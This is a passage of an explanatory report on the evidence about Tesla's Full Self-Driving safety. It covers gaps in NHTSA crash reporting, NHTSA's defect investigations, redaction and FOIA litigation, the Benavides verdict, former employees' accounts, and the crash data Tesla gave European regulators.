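| Crashes the company learns of | 800 | 40 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 0.4 |

By raw count, Company A looks 20 times worse than Company B. Dividing by miles narrows the gap, but A still looks twice as dangerous as B when it is actually twice as safe. Mileage data would therefore not be enough to rank Tesla against a carmaker with weaker telemetry. It would be much more useful for comparing one company's crash rates over time or across road types, as long as the company detects crashes equally well in each case.

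The records also need a lot of cleaning. When IIHS used them to compare driverless cars with human drivers, it discarded 25% of the unique records it examined because the incidents happened off public roads, happened with a person driving, or weren't crashes. It judged 78% of the rest to be less serious than the crashes people normally report to the police, which left about one in six of the original records. These figures are for driverless cars and cover both the earlier and current reporting rules. IIHS says it is unclear how well the new damage threshold matches police data.

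Tesla's own crash counts are hard to check against the federal reports because the two include different crashes. The federal reports include crashes in which only the other car's airbags fired, and crashes up to 30 seconds after FSD was switched off. Tesla's count includes crashes in which a seat-belt pretensioner fired without an airbag, which companies don't have to report to NHTSA unless they meet another condition. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the name of the system version, and without it a reader may be unable to tell FSD from Autopilot.

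### What companies don't have to report

Some omissions follow from the thresholds, while others concern information that NHTSA has never collected under the order. Companies do not have to report:

- how many cars they have on the road, or how far those cars drive
- near misses, including those in which a driver took over just in time
- traffic violations, such as passing a school bus that has stopped with its arm out
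- sudden stops in traffic, or driverless cars that block an ambulance
- congestion, the timing of traffic signals and other details of the scene

The reports give the type of road and the condition of its surface, so a reader can count the reported Tesla crashes on wet highways, for example. But the reader can't calculate a rate per mile, which was also true of California's old disengagement reports.

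Incidents without a crash can be serious. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA, told developers of driverless cars to keep the vehicles from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. It called a car that can't deal safely with emergency responders "a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. In April the Texas Department of Transportation (2026) had suggested that NHTSA give priority to reports of this kind, including those in which a stuck car halts traffic or obstructs a railway. It also asked how NHTSA assesses cars that ignore school buses.

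State officials also object to the omission of minor crashes. AAMVA (2026), the association of state motor vehicle administrators, argues that a car that fails to avoid a crash when another driver makes a mistake may have a defect in how it detects or responds to traffic. The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) cites Noah Goodall's finding that other vehicles rear-end automated cars at five times the national rate. If an automated car brakes for no reason and the car behind taps its bumper, the damage may well be under $1,000, in which case the operator would not have to report it. Reports of a cluster of such crashes could reveal the fault before it caused an injury.

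### What critics asked for, and what NHTSA answered

In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on its plan to keep collecting the reports for three more years. Most of the 14 comments it received supported the plan but proposed changes. The agency responded in its May notice and left the order unchanged. Three weeks later Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked for several of the same changes, citing Reuters' investigation of Tesla's statistics.

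| Request | Who made it | NHTSA's position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | IIHS; Virginia Department of Transportation, for commercial ADS fleets only; the senators | This would change the order's focus and add to the burden. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates. |
| Incidents without a crash | Texas Department of Transportation; the senators | Reports of near misses would add to the burden. |
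| Minor crashes in which another vehicle hit an ADS | Virginia Department of Transportation; AAMVA | Such reports are less likely to lead to action. |
| A duty to report any crash the company has the means to detect | Consumer Reports | The present definition of notice already covers information from any source. |
| Fewer redactions | Consumer Reports; IIHS; Virginia Department of Transportation | Federal law protects confidential business information, and the order limits such claims to three items. |
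| Independent checks on company data | The senators, and some earlier commenters | Checks would delay reports and add to the burden. |

Few of these requests would have produced mileage for FSD. Virginia's request excluded privately owned cars with driver assistance, because their makers may know little about how owners use them. Consumer Reports did not ask for mileage. IIHS asked for monthly miles by location across whole fleets, but it based its argument on a study of driverless cars.

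The senators made the most far-reaching request. A letter from Senator Markey's office urged NHTSA to collect data on miles, fleet size, crash severity, road type and operating conditions. The senators also wanted companies to hand over the data and method behind any public safety claim. They called the current arrangement a market failure, in which people may buy or ride in automated cars because of safety claims that nobody outside the company can test. They also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact its crash reports, which they said no other company does regularly.

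### How good are NHTSA's reasons?

NHTSA's main argument is that the order is an early-warning mechanism for defects, and that it did not design the programme to produce "comparison scorecards". Investigators can spot a possible defect without mileage data. If ten cars of one model drive into parked fire engines, they have good reason to look at the software however far those cars had driven. NHTSA says its Level 2 reports have already informed numerous investigations.

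However, mileage also helps NHTSA spot problems early. Suppose such crashes rise from 10 a year to 20. If the cars drove the same distance in both years, something has probably gone wrong, but if they drove three times as far in the second year, the crash rate has fallen by a third and the agency may have more urgent work. NHTSA can ask Tesla for miles once it opens an investigation, but having them earlier would help it decide which investigations to open.

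The argument about burden is weaker for Tesla than for most carmakers. Tesla already collects this mileage and has broken it down by road class for European regulators. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours and costs about $250 in staff time. If every named company spent two hours a month on a mileage report, that would add about 2,500 hours a year, or 13%, to the 19,208 hours that NHTSA estimates for the whole programme. (This leaves out the cost of building new systems to record the miles, which could be large for companies whose cars don't send them.)

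Carmakers have shown that they can share some mileage data. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, studied data pooled from several manufacturers in a joint project with the government. Some of the data came by telemetry and some from readings dealers took when cars came in for service. Methods varied between companies, but the results agreed with earlier studies of driver-assistance features, and MITRE concluded that such analysis was feasible. However, the study used each vehicle's total mileage, which doesn't show how many miles the car drove with a Level 2 system on.

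NHTSA accepts unconfirmed allegations in crash reports because it wants to hear about crashes within days, while evidence is fresh. That is a good reason not to demand verified reports. But companies could file their mileage separately each month or quarter without delaying crash reports, and independent reviewers could check a sample of the reports later.

NHTSA has a stronger case for leaving out near misses. Unlike crashes, they leave no damage, and people disagree about what counts as a near miss. A company that looked hard for them would also seem less safe than one that didn't. These objections apply less to school-bus violations or blocked ambulances, which police and fire crews can record.

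NHTSA's answer on redaction is only partly convincing. The law prevents it from releasing genuine trade secrets, but companies may ask it to withhold the system version, whether the car was within the conditions its maker designed it for, and the narrative of the crash. Virginia points out that companies often fill in other parts of the form with "see narrative", so redacting the narrative can remove several answers at once. NHTSA also removes exact dates and places to protect privacy, so states can't match the reports with police records to look for crashes that a company failed to report.

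### The carmakers' case for reporting less

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the US, wants NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. If the agency keeps collecting them, the Alliance asks it to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, to match the European rule, and to set deadlines in business days.

The association's best argument is that NHTSA's figures leave out the work of screening claims. A company has to read every crash claim it receives to find out whether it must report the crash. Between 2018 and 2022, carmakers passed an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year to NHTSA under the older early-warning rules. If checking each one took half an hour, the total would be 9,000 hours a year, nearly half of the agency's estimate for the whole order. Many of those claims involve cars without Level 2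 systems, but the systems are becoming more common. By the association's count, about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year offered hands-on Level 2 steering with adaptive cruise control. The association argues that a duty covering so much of the market should go through formal rulemaking, with public comment on the rule itself.

The association is less persuasive when it says NHTSA would still get enough information about Level 2 systems from consumer complaints and the older early-warning reports. Those older reports do not show whether a car had such a system, which is one reason NHTSA created the order. The association also correctly says that the crash data lack context because nobody has adjusted them for miles or fleet size, but collecting mileage data would address that problem better than ending the reports.

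NHTSA refused to drop Level 2 systems from the reporting requirement. It also kept the 30-second window, partly because changing it would make new reports hard to compare with old ones, but it invited more research on how long the window should be.

### The senators' letter and the planned rules

Kirkham (2026), in *US senators ask for review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data*, reported on 16 June that NHTSA was reviewing the senators' letter. The senators had asked for written answers by 6 July to questions including whether the agency had ever requested the data and assumptions behind Tesla's claims. NHTSA does not appear to have published a reply. In its May notice, it had said that marketing was outside the scope of its review of the order, although it does use crash reports to judge whether companies design their systems for foreseeable misuse.

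The next real chance to change the order is a regulation NHTSA is planning that would make it permanent. The agency had not published a proposal as of its May notice, but said a proposed rule may let people comment on the order's nature and scope. That would include mileage, near misses and the 30-second window. NHTSA would not need a new law to require mileage, because Congress already lets it order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions".

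NHTSA plans a separate rule on how to assess the performance of automated driving systems (ADS). According to the federal rulemaking agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, NHTSA intends to identify tests for these systems and metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". The agenda entry covers only ADS, so the rule would not apply to FSD as long as Tesla sells it as a Level 2 system.

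States might not wait for either rule. California already collects mileage from companies that test and run automated cars, and Virginia warned NHTSA that other states may start their own programmes if federal reporting shrinks. NHTSA and the carmakers' association both say they want one national system instead of separate state rules. Virginia argues that the federal data must be good enough for states to rely on.

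## What have investigations, lawsuits and records requests revealed?

Once NHTSA opens an investigation, it can order Tesla to hand over mileage, video and internal documents that the public never sees. NHTSA's published letters to Tesla, lawsuits and interviews with former employees are the most detailed public sources on how FSD fails, but they contain much less about how often it fails.

### NHTSA's open investigations

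NHTSA begins a defect investigation with a preliminary evaluation, which TribLive describes as the first step before the agency could seek a recall. If the agency finds enough cause for concern, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA can close a case at either stage. It uses an audit query to check whether a company has met a legal duty, and a special crash investigation to examine one crash in depth.

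| Subject | Opened | Trigger | Cars | Incidents | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | Four crash reports | 3.2 million | Nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents under review | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Traffic violations on FSD | October 2025 | Complaints, crash reports and news stories | 2.88 million | 58 at opening, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured | Preliminary evaluation |
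| Late crash reports | August 2025 | Reports filed months after the crashes | 2.6 million | More than 120 reports | Audit query |
| Crash in Katy, Texas | June 2026 | A car hit a house | 1 | One death | Special crash investigation |

Reuters counted four active investigations of FSD and Autopilot in May 2026, before the Katy crash. One covers only Autopilot and examines whether a 2023 software recall fixed its safety problems.

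As far as the public record shows, none of the investigations in the table had led to a recall by early December 2026. NHTSA closes some investigations without a recall. In April 2026 it closed one on Actually Smart Summon, a separate feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. The agency had reports of about 100 crashes, but they happened at low speed and injured nobody, and Tesla had updated the software (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026)).

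NHTSA may open another case. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency was reviewing a petition about roughly 1,000 Robotaxis, not customers' cars.

### Cameras that cannot see

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. To compensate, Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this software fails in sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

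NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out the agency's findings as of March 2026, when it upgraded the case. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

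A late warning undermines supervised driving. A driver can see fog but can't easily tell how much of the road the cameras are missing, and may reasonably assume the cameras are working if there is no alert.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

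NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions on 2 July 2026, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them disclose things that Tesla had not publicised:

- Tesla had given investigators an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA wants the emails, tests and meeting notes behind it, because it considers the document relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras.
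- In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked for any testing of how this affected drivers.
- Tesla's engineers often use the term "regressions" as a measure of performance. NHTSA asked for its definition, and whether the definition had changed over time.

The document titled "Radar Saves Us" is not public. The title sounds damning, but the document could be an argument for keeping radar, or a list of cases where radar had helped and the cameras needed to improve.

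NHTSA also listed 15 public statements and asked whether each implied more capability than FSD has. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that it "can drive in whiteout conditions", although its manual warns that snow and fog can significantly degrade performance. NHTSA had referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's crash statistics to the Federal Trade Commission, but here it treats marketing as part of a possible defect, because drivers who believe such statements may be slower to step in.

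Nine crashes are very few for a system that has driven billions of miles, but the true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Even NHTSA may learn little about particular driving conditions from Tesla's response to its July letter. The agency asked for Tesla's monthly mileage by model and driving mode, and for the road class of each crash. It did not ask for mileage by road class or visibility, so a complete answer would still not let it calculate a crash rate for rural roads in fog. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced any findings since.

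### Red lights and oncoming lanes

The second defect investigation concerns how FSD drives when its cameras have a clear view. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two main kinds of incident, in which cars run red lights or enter lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

Six crash reports describe a Tesla on FSD that ran a red light and collided with other vehicles in the intersection. Four of those crashes injured people. At least some of the cars had stopped completely, then set off while the light was still red. Eighteen owners also complained about FSD's behaviour at red lights, and another 18 about cars that crossed double yellow lines, turned into opposing lanes or tried to enter a road the wrong way. Some complaints described more than one failure.

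Tesla usually answers that the driver must supervise and is responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA accepts that this is the driver's duty, but is examining whether FSD sometimes acts too suddenly for anyone to intervene in time. If a car waiting at a red light pulls away at a moderate 2 metres per second squared, it travels 9 metres in three seconds, which could put it in the path of crossing traffic. In that time, the driver must notice that the car is moving, see that the light is still red, and brake. A driver watching the road might manage this, but one who had relaxed because the car had stopped correctly might not.

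In December 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla to judge, for every crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what FSD perceived, what it planned and what the driver did (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025)). If Tesla can answer fully, those timelines would separate the software's mistakes from the driver's failure to catch them, which fleet-wide crash rates can't do.

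By then NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44 when it opened the investigation eight weeks earlier. The publicity may explain much of the increase, since owners who read about an investigation are more likely to report an old incident. Complaints are good evidence that a failure happens, but they don't reliably show whether it is becoming more common.

Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there, but that doesn't show how many other intersections have a similar layout or whether FSD now handles them.

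Tesla's full answers were due on 19 January 2026. Tesla asked for more time on parts of them, including its mileage figures, partly because the request had overlapped with the holidays, and NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 February. In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe the relevant changes it had made to the software. NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed the case since then.

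### Crash reports that arrived months late

Both defect investigations depend partly on Tesla's crash reports, and NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's reporting. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit query after finding that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025)). The rules at the time required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. Tesla had filed many of the late reports in a single batch.

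The agency listed more than 120 reports, a few per cent of those Tesla has filed. One of them is among the four that prompted the visibility investigation.

Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. NHTSA's follow-up letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), adds that some data sources Tesla had designed to identify reportable crashes were not doing so, and that communication faults in some cars may have blocked other alerts. Tesla then searched its older data for crashes it had missed. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had finished that search and requested a list of every relevant system outage since August 2021.

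If the faults kept Tesla from learning of a crash, the period for reporting it had not started. Crash records sitting unexamined on Tesla's servers would count as notice, so NHTSA needs to know whether the records ever reached the company.

NHTSA also asked about a crash that killed four people, which Tesla had not reported under the order. A newspaper had covered the crash in September 2025, when Tesla was blaming a drunk driver. The agency asked what Tesla does when its own data do not support an allegation, since even an unverified allegation can require a report.

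Koopman argues that any Tesla claim based on crash rates is suspect until this inquiry ends. That is too broad for comparisons within Tesla's fleet, because the ratio between crash rates in manual driving and on FSD would not change if the same fault hid an equal share of crashes in both. But Tesla has not said whether its published statistics relied on the faulty data sources, or whether it has corrected them. Its answers to NHTSA were due in November 2025, and the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

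### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove through the brick wall of a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the county sheriff's office that an automated driving assistance system had been on. NHTSA announced a special crash investigation three days later. Since 2016 it has opened nearly 50 such investigations into crashes where a Tesla was suspected of using driver assistance, and about two dozen deaths were reported in those crashes, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

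Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied publicly that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He said that the car had reached 73 mph and that the driver's foot was still on the pedal after the crash.

Both accounts could be true, because a driver can press the accelerator while FSD remains on. If Tesla's data are right, the immediate cause was the driver pressing the accelerator. But the data would not show whether he mistook it for the brake, or whether something FSD did made him reach for a pedal. NHTSA can examine the car's records itself, but it does not appear to have published its findings.

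Tesla published the car's speed and pedal position within days of the Katy crash, which shows that it can release crash data quickly when it wants to. But in its reports to NHTSA, it asks the agency to withhold Tesla's account of almost every crash.

### What a company can keep confidential

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A separate criminal law bars officials from disclosing such information without authorization. Under a 2016 amendment, an agency that withholds a record must also foresee some harm from releasing it.

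In its letters to Tesla, NHTSA explains that a company seeking confidentiality must mark each confidential item in brackets, supply both a complete version and a redacted public one, and send a letter justifying the request along with a signed certificate. NHTSA's lawyers handle the request while its investigators work from the complete version, so redaction keeps information only from the public.

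Tesla withholds all three items that NHTSA lets a company keep confidential on nearly every crash report: the system version, the narrative, and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla had withheld 99.9% of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota had withheld essentially none.

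Tesla's choice matters more than any other company's because it files about 85% of the industry's Level 2 crash reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes by September 2026. Lambert acknowledges that this share alone doesn't indicate danger, since Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems than any other company's customers.

Without the narrative, a report of an intersection crash could describe a Tesla that ran a red light or one that another driver hit from behind.

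### The Washington Post's lawsuit

The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the withheld fields, and Tesla joined the case to oppose their release. By early April 2026, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., had ruled mostly for Tesla and the agency (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, 2026). The judge found that the crash narratives and the hardware and software versions were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. But the judge also found that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the third field, on the system's intended operating conditions, would do any harm.

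Releasing the software version and narrative from every crash report could plausibly hurt Tesla competitively. A rival could see which releases crashed in which situations and learn which of Tesla's engineering changes had worked. Tesla has filed thousands of reports and most carmakers only a handful, so its reports would reveal more. GM's and Honda's openness therefore does not prove that Tesla has nothing to protect.

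The argument for withholding is weaker for some of the information. Owners see the software version on their screens, and Tesla publishes release notes. Competitors would learn little about how to build a better system from a sentence stating that a car failed to stop for a red light. NHTSA could also publish a less detailed version of the same facts, such as whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot and which of ten standard crash types applied. The judge ruled on whether the law allowed NHTSA to withhold these records, and the ruling does not prevent the agency from designing a more informative public form.

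The field on operating conditions, if NHTSA releases it, would probably be more useful for Autopilot than for FSD. It could show how often people crashed while using Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, whereas the entry might be the same for nearly all FSD crashes.

### Matching redacted reports to known deaths

Reporters at Electrek have worked around the redactions by comparing Tesla's reports with local news. Each public report still gives the city, state, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day in UTC. The reporters convert the time to local time, then look for a fatal crash in the same city whose vehicle and time, as given by police, match the report.

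TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two matches from September 2026. At about 3 a.m. on 31 October 2025, a Ford pickup struck a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, and another vehicle hit it. Each crash killed a driver.

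Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November that the investigation had identified three more fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot or FSD was engaged.

The reporters have probably found the right crashes. If a city had a second fatal Tesla crash in the same month, the chance that it happened within ten minutes of the reported time of day would be about one in 72. It would also have to involve the same model on the same kind of road to be confused with the reported one. The method is less reliable in a large city with many crashes, or where police recorded only a rough time.

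Even if a match is correct, Tesla's report indicates only that some driver-assistance system was reportedly on within the 30 seconds before the crash. The public version does not show whether it was Autopilot or FSD, or why the cars in Mesa and Florida stopped. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there, or stopped because the driver was asleep and not responding to its warnings. The driver may also have stopped the car, or it may have broken down. The matches do not show that either system caused a death.

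The press had covered the matched crashes as ordinary accidents, which shows that news coverage can miss the role of driver assistance altogether. A count of FSD deaths from news stories alone would therefore have missed some possible cases, though nobody can say how many. The matches can't be used to calculate a death rate, because they include only fatal crashes that local reporters covered in enough detail to match.

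### What the Benavides case brought out

A lawsuit can examine a single crash in much more detail. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

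In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury also found the driver, McGee, seriously at fault. Tesla's standard defence that the driver is responsible tends to obscure the possibility that both share the blame.

Tesla had said it did not have certain data from the crash, but Koopman writes that the car had sent the data to the company. The injured man and the dead woman's family could test Tesla's statement because parties to a lawsuit can demand documents, question employees under oath and have their own experts examine the evidence, none of which a reader of NHTSA's public file can do. If the same crash happened today, Tesla's public report would probably give the city, month, time, speed and that someone had died, but not the dropped phone or the red light.

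NHTSA can make similar demands, as its letters to Tesla show, but it usually publishes only a summary of what it finds. A trial makes much more of the evidence public and gives plaintiffs a strong incentive to look for records that a company says it doesn't have.

Tesla has appealed the verdict, and on 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026)). They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that Florida law sets this limit. It would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million, based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

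Few cases produce this much information. Reuters notes that Tesla has settled several similar lawsuits without disclosing the terms, and a settlement before trial can leave most of the evidence private. Cases that reach a jury are not a representative sample of crashes, because lawyers are more likely to pursue those with severe injuries and strong evidence. The Benavides case involved Autopilot in 2019, so it is evidence about Tesla's record-keeping and its approach to driver attention, but not about how well FSD drives now.

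Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that a federal appeals court has dismantled a certified class action that accused Tesla of misleading consumers about its cars' self-driving abilities. The ruling makes it less likely that consumer lawsuits will bring out Tesla's files. Owners may still be able to sue individually, but few would find it worth paying for an extensive search of those files to recover the price of one software package.

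### What former Tesla employees described

Reuters obtained accounts from nine former data labellers, who had annotated video from customers' cars to train FSD, and a former self-driving engineer. They described near misses with pedestrians and said FSD had failed to pull over for emergency vehicles and to give motorcyclists enough space. Some clips showed cars that did not brake on freeway exit ramps, including one that hit a concrete wall. In another clip, a car drove into a construction zone and nearly struck the workers.

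Five of the former employees said the clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others higher up treated as a low priority. One said cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Another described a car on FSD doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

Reuters did not see any of the videos and relied on what these people remembered. Seven of the labellers said they would not trust FSD to drive them, but part of their job was to study its mistakes, so they may have overestimated how common those mistakes are. On the other hand, managers may never have assigned them the worst clips.

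The former employees' accounts are more convincing where separate evidence supports them. They recalled a project on sunlight that blinded the cameras, and NHTSA is investigating crashes in glare. They also recalled a project on railway crossings, which NHTSA has included in its investigation of traffic violations. Their accounts of speeding and exit ramps have less support.

Four of the former employees said managers often started new projects in response to news reports or social media posts. The sunlight project began after a video showed light from a passenger's watch blinding a camera and shutting FSD down. Responding to public complaints is sensible, but if complaints guide much of the work, Tesla may fix well-publicised failures sooner than common ones that get little attention.

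The labellers also said that Tesla prepared extensively for the Robotaxi launch in Austin. For months beforehand, Tesla filmed traffic lights, signs and other features in the service area, and labellers annotated the video so that the software could learn to handle those streets. Three of them said the Utah labelling staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch. If the labellers are right, good performance in Austin is weaker evidence of how FSD drives on streets that Tesla has not prepared for, where most of its customers use it.

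## What evidence did Tesla give European regulators?

The European Union requires a carmaker to get approval before it offers a new system, whereas in the United States carmakers certify their own cars and regulators investigate afterwards. Tesla therefore had to make its case for FSD to European regulators. It has since published part of that case, which gives far more detail on collisions and mileage than its American safety page.

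### Why FSD needs an exemption

National authorities such as RDW, the Dutch vehicle regulator, approve new cars and components against common rules. For Level 2 systems the main rulebook is UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems. Tesla argues that the regulation assumes software that follows fixed rules, whereas FSD is a neural network that imitates human drivers. It asked for five exemptions, which would let FSD:

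- start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself on highways, without asking the driver to hold the wheel, as long as a camera can watch the driver
- do the same on all other roads
- begin a manoeuvre even if it has detected an inattentive driver or is already warning one
- corner harder than the regulation permits
- exceed the speed limit it has detected, in certain cases, to keep up with traffic.

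The legal route is Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which covers new technology that conflicts with existing rules. According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as current rules require. FSD does not have to be safer than a human driver, let alone seven times safer, as Tesla advertises. Ford used the same article to get approval for BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system.

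An EU country can grant provisional approval for its own roads, and others may recognise it. EU-wide approval requires a vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree.

In a letter on EU policy making, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) points out that a yes vote would oblige the Commission, under Article 40, to start adapting the rules by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer, not only Tesla, could use the same freedoms. ETSC objects that such a large decision is being made in closed meetings, with no formal chance for outsiders to ask questions.

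### The Dutch approval and its conditions

Tesla approached RDW in late 2024 and received provisional approval on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of the agency's own testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that Tesla's test cars had driven on FSD in Europe. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be able to take over at once.

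RDW compared those test cars with recent Teslas that meet European safety rules but do not have FSD. It concluded that FSD is "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems", because the car monitors the driver strictly and continuously. In an earlier explanation, it had called FSD safer than other such systems. Both statements compare FSD with other driver assistance systems, so the approval does not endorse Tesla's safety comparisons with human drivers.

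European rules require Tesla to report yearly on the system's safety. RDW has temporarily increased this to once a month, and it can investigate further or impose measures on Tesla. RDW must also approve each software update in advance, according to Vasquez's *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report*. In the US, Tesla can release updates without prior approval.

Vasquez also overstates what the rules do by crediting Europe with forcing the data into public view. Tesla reports to RDW, which says that manufacturers' commercially sensitive information limits what it can disclose. If Tesla stopped publishing its European figures, RDW would still receive the company's reports, but the public might not see them.

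It is also unclear who monitors FSD in the countries that have recognised the Dutch approval. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse the reports for those countries. RDW answered that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there (ETSC, 2026).

### Collision rates by road class

Tesla's evidence dashboard contains eight studies, the first of which covers mileage. From January to October 2025, North American customers with the newer Hardware 4 computer drove 1.9 billion miles on FSD, about 4.5 times as many as in the same months of 2024. That total includes 423 million miles on urban collectors (busy streets within towns), 201 million on arterials (main through roads) and 82 million on local access roads. The share of miles driven on highways fell from 68% to 63% in a year, which Tesla attributes to the release of version 13.

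The fifth study, on collision rates, is the main evidence in Tesla's case and the source of the American comparison by road class discussed earlier. The table shows those results as ratios, along with a comparison with European drivers. Each ratio is FSD's rate of major collisions per mile divided by the rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, so 0.55 means 45% fewer major collisions per mile. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

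| Road class | Major collisions on FSD | Major collisions in manual driving, North America | Ratio to North American manual driving | Ratio to European manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 2,430 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) | 1.00 (0.83–1.21) |
| Arterial | 29 | 1,153 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) | 0.57 (0.39–0.84) |
| Urban collector | 162 | 6,275 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) | 0.84 (0.72–1.00) |
| Local access | 49 | 2,810 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) | 0.96 (0.72–1.29) |

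Within North America, the ratios for minor collisions are similar, ranging from 0.41 on arterials to 0.52 on local access roads. Minor collisions are three times as common as major ones, so chance is even less likely to explain the result.

As Tesla acknowledges, neither comparison controls for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving.

Tesla also argues that FSD is improving. Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 40–43% on each of the three non-highway road classes, although only the fall on urban collectors is clearly too large to be chance. The rate on highways rose by 17%, but chance could easily explain this because there were only 29 such collisions in 2024.

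Tesla also cites falling disengagement rates as evidence of improvement and refers readers to its fourth study. The published version of that study has figures on driver fatigue but none on disengagements. Tesla has therefore told regulators that drivers take over less often than before without publishing the rates.

### The missing months

In the dashboard's quarterly tables, the fourth quarter covers only October in both 2024 and 2025. Tesla says it froze the dataset in October 2025 for an audit with RDW that lasted several months, and used the same ten months of 2024 to keep the comparison fair. Manual mileage in the fourth quarter is therefore only about a third of the third quarter's in both years. FSD mileage falls less, to 67% of the third quarter's in 2024 and 40% in 2025, because owners were using it more each month.

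This is a reasonable way to compare two years, but it leaves out November and December, when northern roads are dark and often wet or icy. It also leaves out most driving on version 14. Tesla's European test cars moved from version 13 to 14 around October 2025, and RDW approved version 14.2.2.5, according to Vasquez. Most of the collision evidence therefore comes from older software than Europeans are using.

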